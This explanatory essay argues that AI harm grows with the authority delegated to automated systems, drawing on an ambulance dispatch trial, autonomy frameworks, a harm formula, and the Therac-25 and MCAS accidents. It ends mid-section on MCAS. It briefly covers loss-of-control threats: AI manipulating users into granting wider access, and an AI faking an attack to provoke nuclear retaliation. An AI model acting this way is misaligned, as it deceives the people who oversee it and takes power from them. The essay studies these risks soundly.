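# Why AI risk depends on how much society delegates life-and-death decisions to automated systems

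## What it means to delegate a life-and-death decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler software already take part in life-and-death decisions. They help rank emergency calls and read X-rays, and they steer cars and aircraft. Much of the debate about AI risk concerns what these systems can do. Another argument holds that the authority and trust people give a system limit how much harm it can do, so the same program might be harmless when it advises people and deadly when it decides for them. Judging this argument requires a clear account of what it means to delegate a decision, because the word "delegation" covers very different arrangements.

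### One ambulance, two patients

A dispatch centre sometimes has two patients waiting and only one free ambulance. This happens often enough in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, where half a million people share 32 ambulances at peak hours, that Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) could run a randomised trial on it, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*.

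In the ordinary arrangement a person decides. The ambulance dispatcher talks to the nurses who took the calls, and sends the vehicle to the patient they judge to be worse off. (Even here the people are not quite alone. The nurses question callers with the help of a rule-based program, which produces a priority level ranging from lights and sirens down to a referral elsewhere.)

In a randomly chosen half of the trial's cases, a mark on the dispatcher's screen showed which patient a machine-learning model rated at higher risk. The mark was red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher still conferred with the nurses and gave the order. Across 1,245 cases, the ambulance went first to the patient who turned out to be sicker, on a standard score of vital signs, 68.3% of the time with the mark and 62.5% without it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs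 from 1.00 to 1.63, so the true effect could be close to zero. The trial also ended short of its planned 1,500 cases.

Nobody in Sweden tried the remaining two arrangements. Under a veto, the software would assign the ambulance to its top-ranked patient, and the order would go out unless the dispatcher cancelled it within, say, twenty seconds. With the machine alone, the order would go out without the dispatcher being able to cancel it, and the dispatcher would read about it in a log.

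| Arrangement | Who ranks the patients | Who chooses | If the dispatcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Dispatcher and nurses | Dispatcher | The ambulance stays where it is |
| Person with machine advice | Software, then dispatcher and nurses | Dispatcher | The ambulance stays where it is |
| Machine subject to veto | Software | Software, unless the dispatcher cancels | The ambulance goes to the software's pick |
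| Machine alone | Software | Software | The ambulance goes to the software's pick |

When planning the trial, Spangler and colleagues simulated the model on random pairs of patients and found that it would identify the sicker one 70.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for dispatchers' actual choices in a pilot. This seems to favour the bottom row, but dispatchers in the trial first set aside cases that should be decided on other grounds, such as the patients' locations, a patient lying outdoors in the cold, or medical staff already at the scene. A machine acting alone would have to handle those cases too, and a simulation scored on vital signs does not show how it would do so.

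### Delegation, formal authority and effective authority

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting an automated system make it or carry it out in place of a person. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, similarly defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. The definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes assigning responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome.

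That is a sensible standard for a firm that hires a contractor, but it fits software poorly. A dispatch centre could hand the choice of patient to a program in an afternoon, but it could not discipline the program afterwards, and the people who remain accountable might have had no part in the choice. The thinner definition is more useful for thinking about risk because it covers cases in which authority moved and nobody took on the responsibility.

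Even the thin definition is hard to apply in some cases. Under one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for the field, humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) reports that Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, found it hard to say what would violate this principle, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate everything the systems do. He thought what matters is that people have decided which decisions the machine makes. He also saw why this gets harder with flexible systems. People who tell a capable assistant to solve a problem rely on unstated assumptions about how it will do so, such as that it will not murder anybody along the way.

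"Authority" can mean two things. *Formal authority* is what the governing rules and settings permit a system to decide or do. *Effective authority* is how far the system's output determines the outcome, including when people accept that output without examining it. The Swedish model had no formal authority, since it could not send an ambulance anywhere. Its effective authority is an empirical question. A rough test would be to count how often the ambulance would change direction if the mark were moved from one patient to the other. If it always would, the model would be determining where the ambulance goes, even if the protocol assigned that decision to the dispatcher.

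Advice can also have very little effect. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) gave dispatchers in Copenhagen machine support for spotting cardiac arrest during emergency calls. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, a later paper from Singapore, reports that the dispatchers did not become significantly better at spotting it. They may have disregarded the machine, or its advice may have added little to what they had already heard.

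People, too, can hold formal authority over a decision without controlling its outcome. Liu and Xu (2025) insist in *Human-controllable AI* that a person's choices must shape what the system does. If a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, she must be able to change it and have her version take effect; otherwise, her authority is only formal.

Two common phrases describe where the person stands. With a *human in the loop*, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself and a person watching can stop it. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, because she is busy, or unsure, or looking at another screen. In the loop, her silence holds the ambulance back; on the loop, it sends the ambulance to the software's pick. Neither default is safe in dispatch, where a patient can die waiting for an approval as well as from a wrong order.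 And both phrases describe formal authority only. A dispatcher who approves every recommendation within a second is still, by definition, in the loop. (Researchers call the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence *automation bias*.)

### Which part of the decision the machine takes over

A life-and-death decision involves several tasks, and designers can automate some of them and leave the rest to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

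*Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* describes a dispatcher's work on a call in nearly the same steps: gather the important facts, assess how acute the case is, allocate resources, and give instructions. Speech-recognition software that listens alongside the dispatcher, picks out signs of danger, and suggests follow-up questions automates part of the gathering. The Swedish risk model automates analysis. Software that picked the patient would automate the choice, and software that sent the order to the crew would automate the action.

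The stages refined an older scheme by Sheridan and Verplank, which placed systems on a single scale of ten levels of automation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in a piece for STS Roundtable, objects that a single scale can represent only cases where more automation means less human control, and that it implies full automation is the goal. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

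The Swedish trial partly supports Shneiderman, since the dispatchers gained a tool for analysis and still made the choice. But analysis and choice are harder to separate than the four-stage scheme suggests. A risk score beside each patient is analysis, while a mark beside only one patient is already most of a choice. Spangler and colleagues themselves describe the marked patient as the one the model proposed. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Here, the dispatcher who used to compare two patients now also has to decide whether to disagree with a mark.

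A newer scheme sorts systems by the role they leave to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer means an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It has five levels:

- An *operator* plans and decides, and the agent helps when asked.
- A *collaborator* shares planning and work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
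- A *consultant* gives feedback and direction while the agent leads, and may have no way to take direct control.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- An *observer* can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The approver is a human in the loop only for actions that somebody thought to put on the approval list or that the agent itself recognises as consequential. The essay acknowledges that this recognition may be difficult, and raises the concern that users may approve actions without looking. The observer is on the loop, and intervenes with a switch that shuts off all agent activity. In a dispatch centre, using that switch to stop one wrongly sent ambulance would also stop all the others.

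The essay mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. This matters if the risk lies in delegation, because people choose how much authority a system gets, and a better model does not automatically get more. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. A program that ranks patients unsupervised all night is highly autonomous, but it cannot send a vehicle unless it is connected to the dispatch system.

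Levels of autonomy can still mislead, because they describe formal authority over a decision much better than actual control of it. The essay compares an agent that earns money unaided with one that needs a simple approval first, and concludes that their risks are similar if the user can be expected to approve.

### Which decisions count

Tomašev and colleagues list criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects) among the features of a delegated task. A life-and-death decision is highly critical and hard to reverse, because a wrong answer can kill or gravely injure someone, and past a certain moment nobody can take it back. A financial trade is also irreversible, but it rarely kills anyone. A wrong drug recommendation that a doctor will review tomorrow morning is critical, but it can still be corrected until then.

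These decisions fall mainly into five fields: the use of force, medical care, transport, emergency response, and public decisions that affect someone's safety, such as whether a frail person keeps the help that lets them live at home. Few look dramatic at the time. In the Swedish trial, for example, nurses had rated every patient as low priority, but the trial was worth running because some low-priority patients deteriorate.

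Liu and Xu propose giving software less authority as risk rises. It may decide routine matters by itself and propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate. In high-risk operations such as surgery or the use of weapons, it should only support a human who makes the final decision. This is a reasonable rule for formal authority, but it does not provide the conditions a human needs to make a meaningful decision, a problem people noticed long before software was common.

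### Wiener, Weizenbaum and "executive control"

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people can always intervene in a machine's operation because they made it. As modest evidence, he cited checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

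Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but argued that they may need longer to understand it than it needs to act, so their criticism would come too late to matter. A working switch is not enough either, because the person at the switch also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient cannot stand up because his muscles, though healthy, send back no sense of the body's position. This led to his best-known conclusion, that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be quite sure they gave it the purpose they really want. He expected learning machines to control the button in a push-button war. They would have to learn from war games, because getting enough experience from real wars would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country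 wanted, a machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

This is a direct objection to relying on a human on the loop, and it is stronger when the process is faster. An ambulance takes minutes to arrive, so a dispatcher who notices a mistake can radio the crew, but a missile does not leave that much time. Wiener also illustrated effective authority with the clever Greek slave of a dull Roman, who he wrote must often have dominated his master's actions even though the law gave him no authority.

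Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who in the 1960s wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a conversation with a psychologist, objected on other grounds. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. Just Tech's entry on the book explains that deciding is a computation that can eventually be programmed, while choosing comes from judgment, which includes things like emotion that can't be reduced to calculation. Weizenbaum accepted that AI might be possible, but argued that however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). He also thought the danger extended beyond machines. Lecture notes on the book from the University of St Andrews recount his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam, felt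 that moral opposition would not be enough, and so proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

A slower machine or a better-informed supervisor would partly answer Wiener but not Weizenbaum, whose objection does not depend on how often the machine is wrong. This makes his position hard to defend if a ranking model really does get the ambulance to the sicker patient more often. Someone would have to explain to the patients the model would have reached first why a human choice was worth the wait. Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing offers a partial answer, since comparing two patients' likely vital signs looks a lot like deciding, while settling what an ambulance service owes to whom looks like choosing. But it is unclear where the line falls in a case like the patient lying out in the cold.

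*Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (The Conversation, 2023), by Guillaume Thierry, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Bangor University, explicitly links delegation to mass death. Thierry had felt relaxed about AI for years because he thought of it as an adviser. He changed his mind when he considered the prospect of "executive control", which roughly means formal authority over both the choice and the action. An AI would have this control if it prescribed a patient's treatment rather than only reading the X-ray. He imagines systems that shut off heating in midwinter, or that crash all of the roughly 22,000 planes in the air at a given time and kill several million people. He concludes that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but that this depends "in large part" on humans deciding to give it executive control.

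The essay presents scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Its weakest part is its explanation of why a machine in control would do such things. Thierry argues that a system without emotion or empathy amounts to a perfect psychopath, but Wiener's example of a bottle factory shows that a machine can do harm without being like a psychopath. The factory is programmed for maximum output, and by the time its owner learns he should have stopped production, unsalable bottles have already bankrupted him.

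The claim about executive control does not depend on that psychology. The words "in large part" do qualify it, though, and Thierry himself describes an exception. He writes that a sufficiently powerful system could fake an attack on a country with nuclear weapons and so trigger a retaliation that humans initiate. In that scenario, people hold all the executive control over the weapons but act on false information.

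## Why harm grows with the authority a system holds

Other writers have made Thierry's point about executive control more carefully. A system can hurt people only by changing something in the world. People largely decide what it can change, since they choose where to use it, what to connect it to, and what it may do without approval. Every system makes mistakes, and the checks around it miss some of them. So the more decisions people hand over, the more harm the system's mistakes will do.

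The conclusion follows from the steps, but it covers only the harm the machine causes. A hospital considering delegating a decision should care about all the harm, including what its staff would cause by deciding themselves, because delegation can increase deaths caused by the machine and still reduce total deaths.

### Capability, power and permission

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability does no harm by itself. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed life. They propose splitting the vague notion of intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Power here means the ability to modify one's environment. A chess program can beat every living person and still have almost no power.

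Narayanan later said on the podcast Hard Fork that power is a property of both the AI system and its environment, and "that environment is something that we control" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). By this measure, even a flawless version of the Swedish ranking model would have had little power of its own.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to safety, arguing that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so institutions have many chances to intervene in between. They also think many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

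*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives instructions based on a similar idea. Researchers do not yet understand well how a system's capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control, so the playbook focuses on three things that people can limit from outside the system. The dispatch examples in this table are illustrations.

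| Limit | What it covers | In a dispatch centre | Advice in the playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The intended use and the environment | Ranking live emergency calls, as opposed to replaying last year's | Decide whether the setting is high-stakes, and look for failures that could spread to connected systems |
| Affordances | The resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world | A link to the ambulance radio network | Ask whether the task needs the link, and consider every action it makes possible |
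| Permissions | What the system may do through its affordances | The program may send an ambulance only after a nurse agrees | Grant the minimum the task needs, and weigh the gains from wider permissions against the loss of oversight |

An old rule in computer security, called "least privilege", is to grant a program only the permissions it needs. Permissions are close to what the previous section called formal authority. Removing an affordance is a firmer limit than restricting permissions, because a program with no link to the radio network cannot use the network even if somebody gets the settings wrong.

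Useful affordances tend to be broad. A program that uses email to confirm a hospital bed can also use it to ask a stranger for a favour. The actions an affordance allows depend partly on how capable the system is, so a list of them that was complete for one model may be too short for its successor. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances.

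In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rank systems on five levels. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of this last level, where a system could override human control.

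They reached this view by gathering statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and the news, identifying 14 values such as accuracy and privacy, and reasoning about how rising autonomy affects each. They conclude that risks to safety and security grow, while for efficiency and a few other values both benefits and risks grow. They grant that robots could save lives by defusing bombs. Their analysis identifies where harm could come from, but they did not compare accident rates across the five levels of autonomy, so it doesn't show how fast risk rises from one level to the next.

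The scale used by Mitchell and colleagues tracks a system's control over a program, not its control over the world. A model that only picks between two prewritten paths is harmless if both lead to help pages, but dangerous if one launches a missile. An agent that writes its own code on a sealed-off computer may hurt nobody. Mitchell and colleagues partly account for this in their discussion of flexibility, where they note that an agent with access to a bank account can drain it. But anyone ranking systems by danger would need to consider what each system can do in the world as well as its level on the scale.

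In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence that a human check can catch a catastrophic mistake, at least when people have something to compare the machine's output with. But one near miss is too little to estimate how much the risk rises as people cede more control.

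In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which proposes rules for who may use which AI systems, Toh and Jain (2026) make the stronger claim that autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction. They observe that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks depending on how autonomously they act. They still treat capability as a separate criterion, and they assign each system to the strictest tier that any criterion indicates. A highly capable system therefore faces tight restrictions even if it only answers questions.

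### A formula for total harm

A short formula shows what authority multiplies, and what it leaves alone:

H = N × s × [a × p × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × q]

- H is the expected harm, here in deaths.
- N is the number of decisions.
- s is the average harm from each uncaught error.
- a is the share of decisions that people delegate to the machine.
- p is the machine's error rate.
- c is the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that people detect and correct before they do harm.
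- q is the error rate of people deciding alone.

The machine makes a × N of the decisions and gets a fraction p of them wrong. People catch a fraction c of those errors, which leaves a × N × p × (1 − c) uncaught. People make the other (1 − a) × N decisions and get a fraction q of them wrong. Adding the two groups of errors and multiplying by s gives the formula.

H is a risk in the sense of probability multiplied by consequence. This is one of four common meanings of the word that Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Others include the unwanted event itself and the probability that it happens. In her example, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice and an average liability claim of $500,000 give an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation.

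To see what delegation does, it helps to rearrange the terms:

H = N × s × [q + a × (p × (1 − c) − q)]

With no delegation, a is zero and the harm is N × s × q. Delegating more decisions increases a, and total harm changes linearly with a. It rises only if p × (1 − c), the rate of machine errors that people fail to catch, is greater than q, the rate of errors people would make alone.

By contrast, the harm from the machine's own errors, N × s × a × p × (1 − c), rises with a, the share of decisions delegated, whenever the machine makes any errors that people miss. Mitchell and colleagues are right about this part. Toh and Jain's "multiplies" also fits, since doubling a doubles this harm, other things being equal. Neither claim is enough to decide whether a hospital should delegate.

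Suppose a health service makes 100,000 decisions a year, and that the machine errs in 2% of cases and people err in 1.5%. Suppose also that one uncaught error in a hundred kills a patient, so s, the expected number of deaths per uncaught error, is 0.01.

| Arrangement | Uncaught errors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 1,500 | 15 |
| Machine decides everything, people catch 50% of its errors | 1,000 | 10 |
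| Machine decides everything, people catch 10% of its errors | 1,800 | 18 |

The break-even catch rate is 1 − q/p, where p is the machine's error rate and q is the human error rate. Here it is 25%. If checks catch a larger share of the machine's errors than that, handing over every decision saves lives even though the machine errs more often than people. If the machine erred less often than people, as some systems do, delegation would save lives without any checks.

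The comparison is a little unfair to the people, however, because only the machine has a reviewer. If a second person reviewed every human decision and caught half the mistakes, q would fall to 0.75% and the deaths to 7.5, fewer than the machine would cause with an equally good reviewer. A service that can afford reviewers for its software could perhaps afford them for its staff, so q should reflect whatever checks people would really have.

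The catch rate may also change as delegation spreads. Suppose the service first hands over a tenth of its decisions, and staff with time to spare catch half of the machine's errors. Deaths fall from 15 to 14.5. Encouraged, the managers hand over the rest. Staff now have ten times as many outputs to check and catch only 10% of the errors, and deaths climb to 18. The pilot result was correct for the pilot, but nobody should have expected the same catch rate after the expansion. (How well people catch a machine's errors in practice is a question for experiments, and the answer depends heavily on their working conditions.)

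Harm also depends on which decisions go to the machine. Suppose half of the 100,000 decisions are routine, with error rates of 0.5% for the machine and 1% for people, and half are hard, with error rates of 3.5% for the machine and 2% for people. The overall rates are still 2% and 1.5%. With a catch rate of 10%, delegating everything results in 18 deaths, as before. Delegating only the routine half results in about 12, which is better than leaving everything to people. But somebody has to recognise the routine cases in advance, and in the Swedish dispatch trial some patients whom nurses had rated low priority later deteriorated.

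### How much damage a fault does before someone stops it

The formula uses a fixed harm per error, but in practice a fault can repeat, and the harm depends on how long the fault continues. Scharre (2016) bases a measure on this in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. His measure, *damage potential*, is the amount of damage an autonomous system could do, if it failed, before a person could correct it.

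How much damage a weapon could do depends on how heavily armed it is and what it attacks. It also depends on how long a failure goes uncorrected, how fast the weapon strikes, how much ammunition it carries, and how far it can travel. Scharre compares an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance with a small drone armed with a pistol. Both could be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do vastly more damage.

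The core of the measure fits in one line:

D = h × (the smaller of M and r × t)

D is the damage, h is the harm from each wrong action, r is the number of wrong actions per hour, t is the hours until someone stops the system, and M is the most actions it can take before it runs out of ammunition or anything else it needs. If a faulty dispatch program sends six ambulances an hour to the wrong patients, a supervisor who notices after half an hour has three bad orders to deal with. If nobody notices until the end of a ten-hour night shift, there are sixty, even though the program's error rate per decision is the same.

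The human's role mostly affects how long a fault continues before someone stops it. A human in the loop can refuse to approve the next action. A human on the loop must first notice that something is wrong and work out what to do, which adds to the delay. With no human in either role, the fault may continue until the task ends. Scharre notes that even a human in the loop may learn of a failure only after it has happened, so they can't necessarily prevent the first wrong strike, but they can prevent later ones.

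Reviewers who catch few errors before they do harm could still be worth having if they stop a fault after its third victim, but they need enough time to act. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel and brake for its passenger. In dense traffic at highway speed, with an inattentive passenger, the wheel gives "merely the illusion of control". In a slow car with an attentive passenger, it might prevent the car from killing many pedestrians.

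Scharre applies the measure to four weapons that hunt enemy radars. Two are munitions that destroy themselves on impact, and two are hypothetical drones that return to base. One weapon of each type attacks targets that a person has approved, and the other selects its own. If all four had the same defective targeting software, a single-use munition could hit one wrong target. The drone that selects its own targets could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition, which he describes as the most extreme case.

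Reversibility determines how much of D people can undo once they notice it. A doctor can sometimes treat a patient given the wrong drug with an antidote, but nobody can undo a bomb's explosion. Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by a property similar to reversibility, persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. They reserve "strict" loss of control for harm that is both maximal and permanent, such as human extinction. A fast, irreversible system leaves so little time for correction that people need to find its faults before they switch it on.

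### When identical systems fail together

Scharre's measure also covers every weapon of the same type. A software flaw in one is likely to be in all the others, so he argues that militaries must consider the damage the whole group could do if it failed at once. In such a *correlated failure*, many errors occur at the same time because many decisions depend on the same system.

He gives a real example, though he uses it to show how testers miss interactions between software and its environment. When eight F-22 fighter jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, nearly causing a catastrophe. Eight human pilots would be very unlikely to all lose the ability to fly at the same moment.

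Correlated faults can make the worst case far worse without changing the average harm. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a software fault that kills 10 patients. If each hospital has its own separate system, the group averages one fault and 10 deaths a year. If they all share one system and any fault hits every hospital at once, the average is still 10 deaths a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths.

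| | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year without deaths | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of 100 or more deaths in a year | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of ten years without deaths | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 90% |

The last row should worry a regulator because past deaths are a poor guide to the shared system's risk. Over a decade, separate systems would probably have about ten faults, and after each one the other 99 hospitals could check their own software. The shared system would most likely have none, so anyone who judged safety by past deaths would prefer it, even though a fault in it would kill 1,000 people.

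The harm per hospital might also rise when all of them fail together, since patients can normally go to a neighbouring hospital when only one fails. The two averages would then differ.

Sharing a system still has advantages, because one supplier can afford more testing than a hundred small ones, and one repair fixes every copy. If sharing cut the yearly chance of a fault from 1% to 0.2%, the average would drop to 2 deaths a year, but there would still be a 1 in 500 chance each year of 1,000 deaths. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much worse we judge a disaster to be than the same number of scattered deaths, which the average doesn't measure. Buying different products may not reduce the risk much if they all rely on the same underlying model.

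Scattered failures can also have a larger effect than their death toll suggests. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller disruptions caused by AI could accumulate and interact, weakening institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse. She is writing about civilisation as a whole and does not estimate how likely this is. The left-hand column of the table depends on the assumption that faults in separate places stay separate, and her causal hypothesis casts doubt on it.

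### What is true by definition and what needs evidence

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and say they consider it a very weak claim. Some of the argument about authority is also almost tautological. A system that can't affect anything can't hurt anyone, and if more decisions depend on an error-prone machine while everything else stays the same, its errors will cause more harm.

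The argument gets even closer to a tautology if "authority" means effective authority. Any death that followed from a machine's output would then count as proof that the machine had authority, so a hospital could not use the argument to predict anything. It could if "authority" meant something people can set in advance, such as permissions, but those predictions could be wrong. Staff may follow advice so faithfully that a system with no formal authority decides who gets treated, or a system may act through access that nobody granted. How often either happens is an empirical question.

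The formula needs the machine's error rate in the conditions where people will use it, and tests may not cover those conditions. Scharre writes that complex autonomous systems may behave safely in most conditions, contrary to the common view that they are simply unpredictable, but that nobody can verify their behaviour in all of them. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the best of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors, though most might never matter.

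Automated systems can also make mistakes that people do not expect. Scharre describes a study in which neural networks, programs that learn from examples, were given images that looked to people like static or wavy lines and identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A reviewer who knows only how human colleagues go wrong may not think to look for such errors. Current systems are far better than the image classifiers of 2015, but people cannot tell from a low average error rate where the remaining errors will occur.

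Narayanan's claim that "we" control the environment also needs evidence. A hospital controls its own settings, but perhaps not what its supplier changes in the next update, and it may have little choice about using the software if its competitors do. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into more complex and higher-stakes settings, with broader permissions and more ways to act. They think society will very likely face a loss-of-control threat at some point, though they explicitly give no numerical estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think controlling AI does not seem particularly hard. Both groups have a similar picture of how harm comes about, but they disagree about whether people will keep the limits in place.

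Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, while Stix and colleagues want institutions to prepare for systems that manipulate users into granting more access. These positions could turn out to conflict in practice, but the prediction could be right and the preparation still necessary. An overworked nurse who gives a program wider permissions is usually acting in her own interest, because doing so saves her time today and the added risk falls mostly on patients.

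Capability matters in every version of the argument. Most obviously, a better system has a lower p, so it does less harm with the same authority, but the harm does not fall to zero. Stix and colleagues point out that even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, ordinary malfunctions might still occur.

People are also more tempted to trust a better system. In the invented health service, the machine decides everything and staff catch half of its errors, which leaves 10 deaths a year. Suppose a new version halves the machine's error rate from 2% to 1%. If staff kept checking as before, deaths would fall to 5. But the machine now makes fewer errors than people, who err in 1.5% of cases, so the managers move the reviewers to other work. With nobody checking, deaths return to 10. If the service also makes twice as many decisions because the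 software is cheap, deaths rise to 20.

The better model isn't to blame for those deaths, and the managers weren't foolish. They found that the machine did better than people deciding alone, but they should have compared it with the machine plus its reviewers. The extra 100,000 decisions may also have saved more than ten lives. The formula can't show this because it includes the harm from errors but not the benefit of correct decisions.

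Institutions do not always give in to this temptation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. This is an example of restraint in a life-and-death field, although they present it as one of institutions struggling to change. The same difficulty may make an organisation just as slow to withdraw software that has started to fail.

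## Accidents after software was given direct control

Accident investigators can explain how a particular fault got past everyone who might have stopped it, which the harm formula leaves out. They have done this for a radiation machine, an airliner and a missile battery. In all three cases, people gave software more control over a dangerous action, and either removed the safeguards around it or relied on safeguards they had not properly tested.

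### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses. Some of the patients died, and others were seriously injured. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had installed only 11 of the machines, according to Feitelson's lecture slides on the paper.

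The machine could treat a patient with a low-intensity electron beam or with X-rays, which required a much more intense beam. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror and a light for aiming at the patient. This position had no instrument to measure the dose, because nobody expected the beam to be on.

Manufacturers traditionally used interlocks to check that everything was in place before treatment started. An interlock is a device that blocks an action unless a condition is met, like the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. On the Therac-25, software checks replaced many of the hardware interlocks, as Leveson and Turner explain in their sidebar *Turntable Positioning*.

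Replacing hardware interlocks with software checks gave the Therac-25's software more authority, even though its job may have looked much the same. On an earlier machine, software could request the beam, but an interlock would block it if the turntable was in the wrong position. The Therac-25's software often had to both request the beam and check that it was safe, so a fault that an interlock would have made harmless could now kill someone.

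Feitelson attributes the accidents to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, so the same keystrokes can be harmless one day and dangerous the next. Testers can easily miss such a fault.

The operator had little chance of stopping an overdose in progress because the beam came in pulses too fast for a person to react to. People had much more time to act between accidents, but the accidents continued for 19 months, partly because people overlooked the software. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, an online summary of the case, the first safety analysis left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it. When problems began, investigators assumed that the hardware was to blame and examined only that.

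In February 1987, after talks with the US Food and Drug Administration and a group of users, the manufacturer, AECL, announced changes to the Therac-25. One was a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner note that it essentially acts as a hardware interlock and protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* also recommended ten hardware changes, the most significant being interlocks.

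The circuit works even if nobody ever finds the fault in the software. It reduces what Scharre calls damage potential by limiting the machine to one wrong pulse. But the circuit has to be independent of the software to do this, and Leveson warns in *The Therac-25: 30 Years Later* that software often controls the hardware backups manufacturers still use.

Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software and managed its quality, as Leveson acknowledges in a later account, *Medical Devices*. The evidence that an independent limit was missing is much stronger than the evidence about why AECL thought it could do without one.

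### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' involvement. Boeing added it because the MAX's new, larger engines made the aircraft unstable in some situations. If a sensor showed that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

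Boeing first designed MCAS to make only small movements of the stabiliser, then redesigned it to make much larger ones, of up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. MCAS could also act repeatedly, so a crew that countered one movement might soon face another. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a faulty reading from that sensor could set off a series of large movements.

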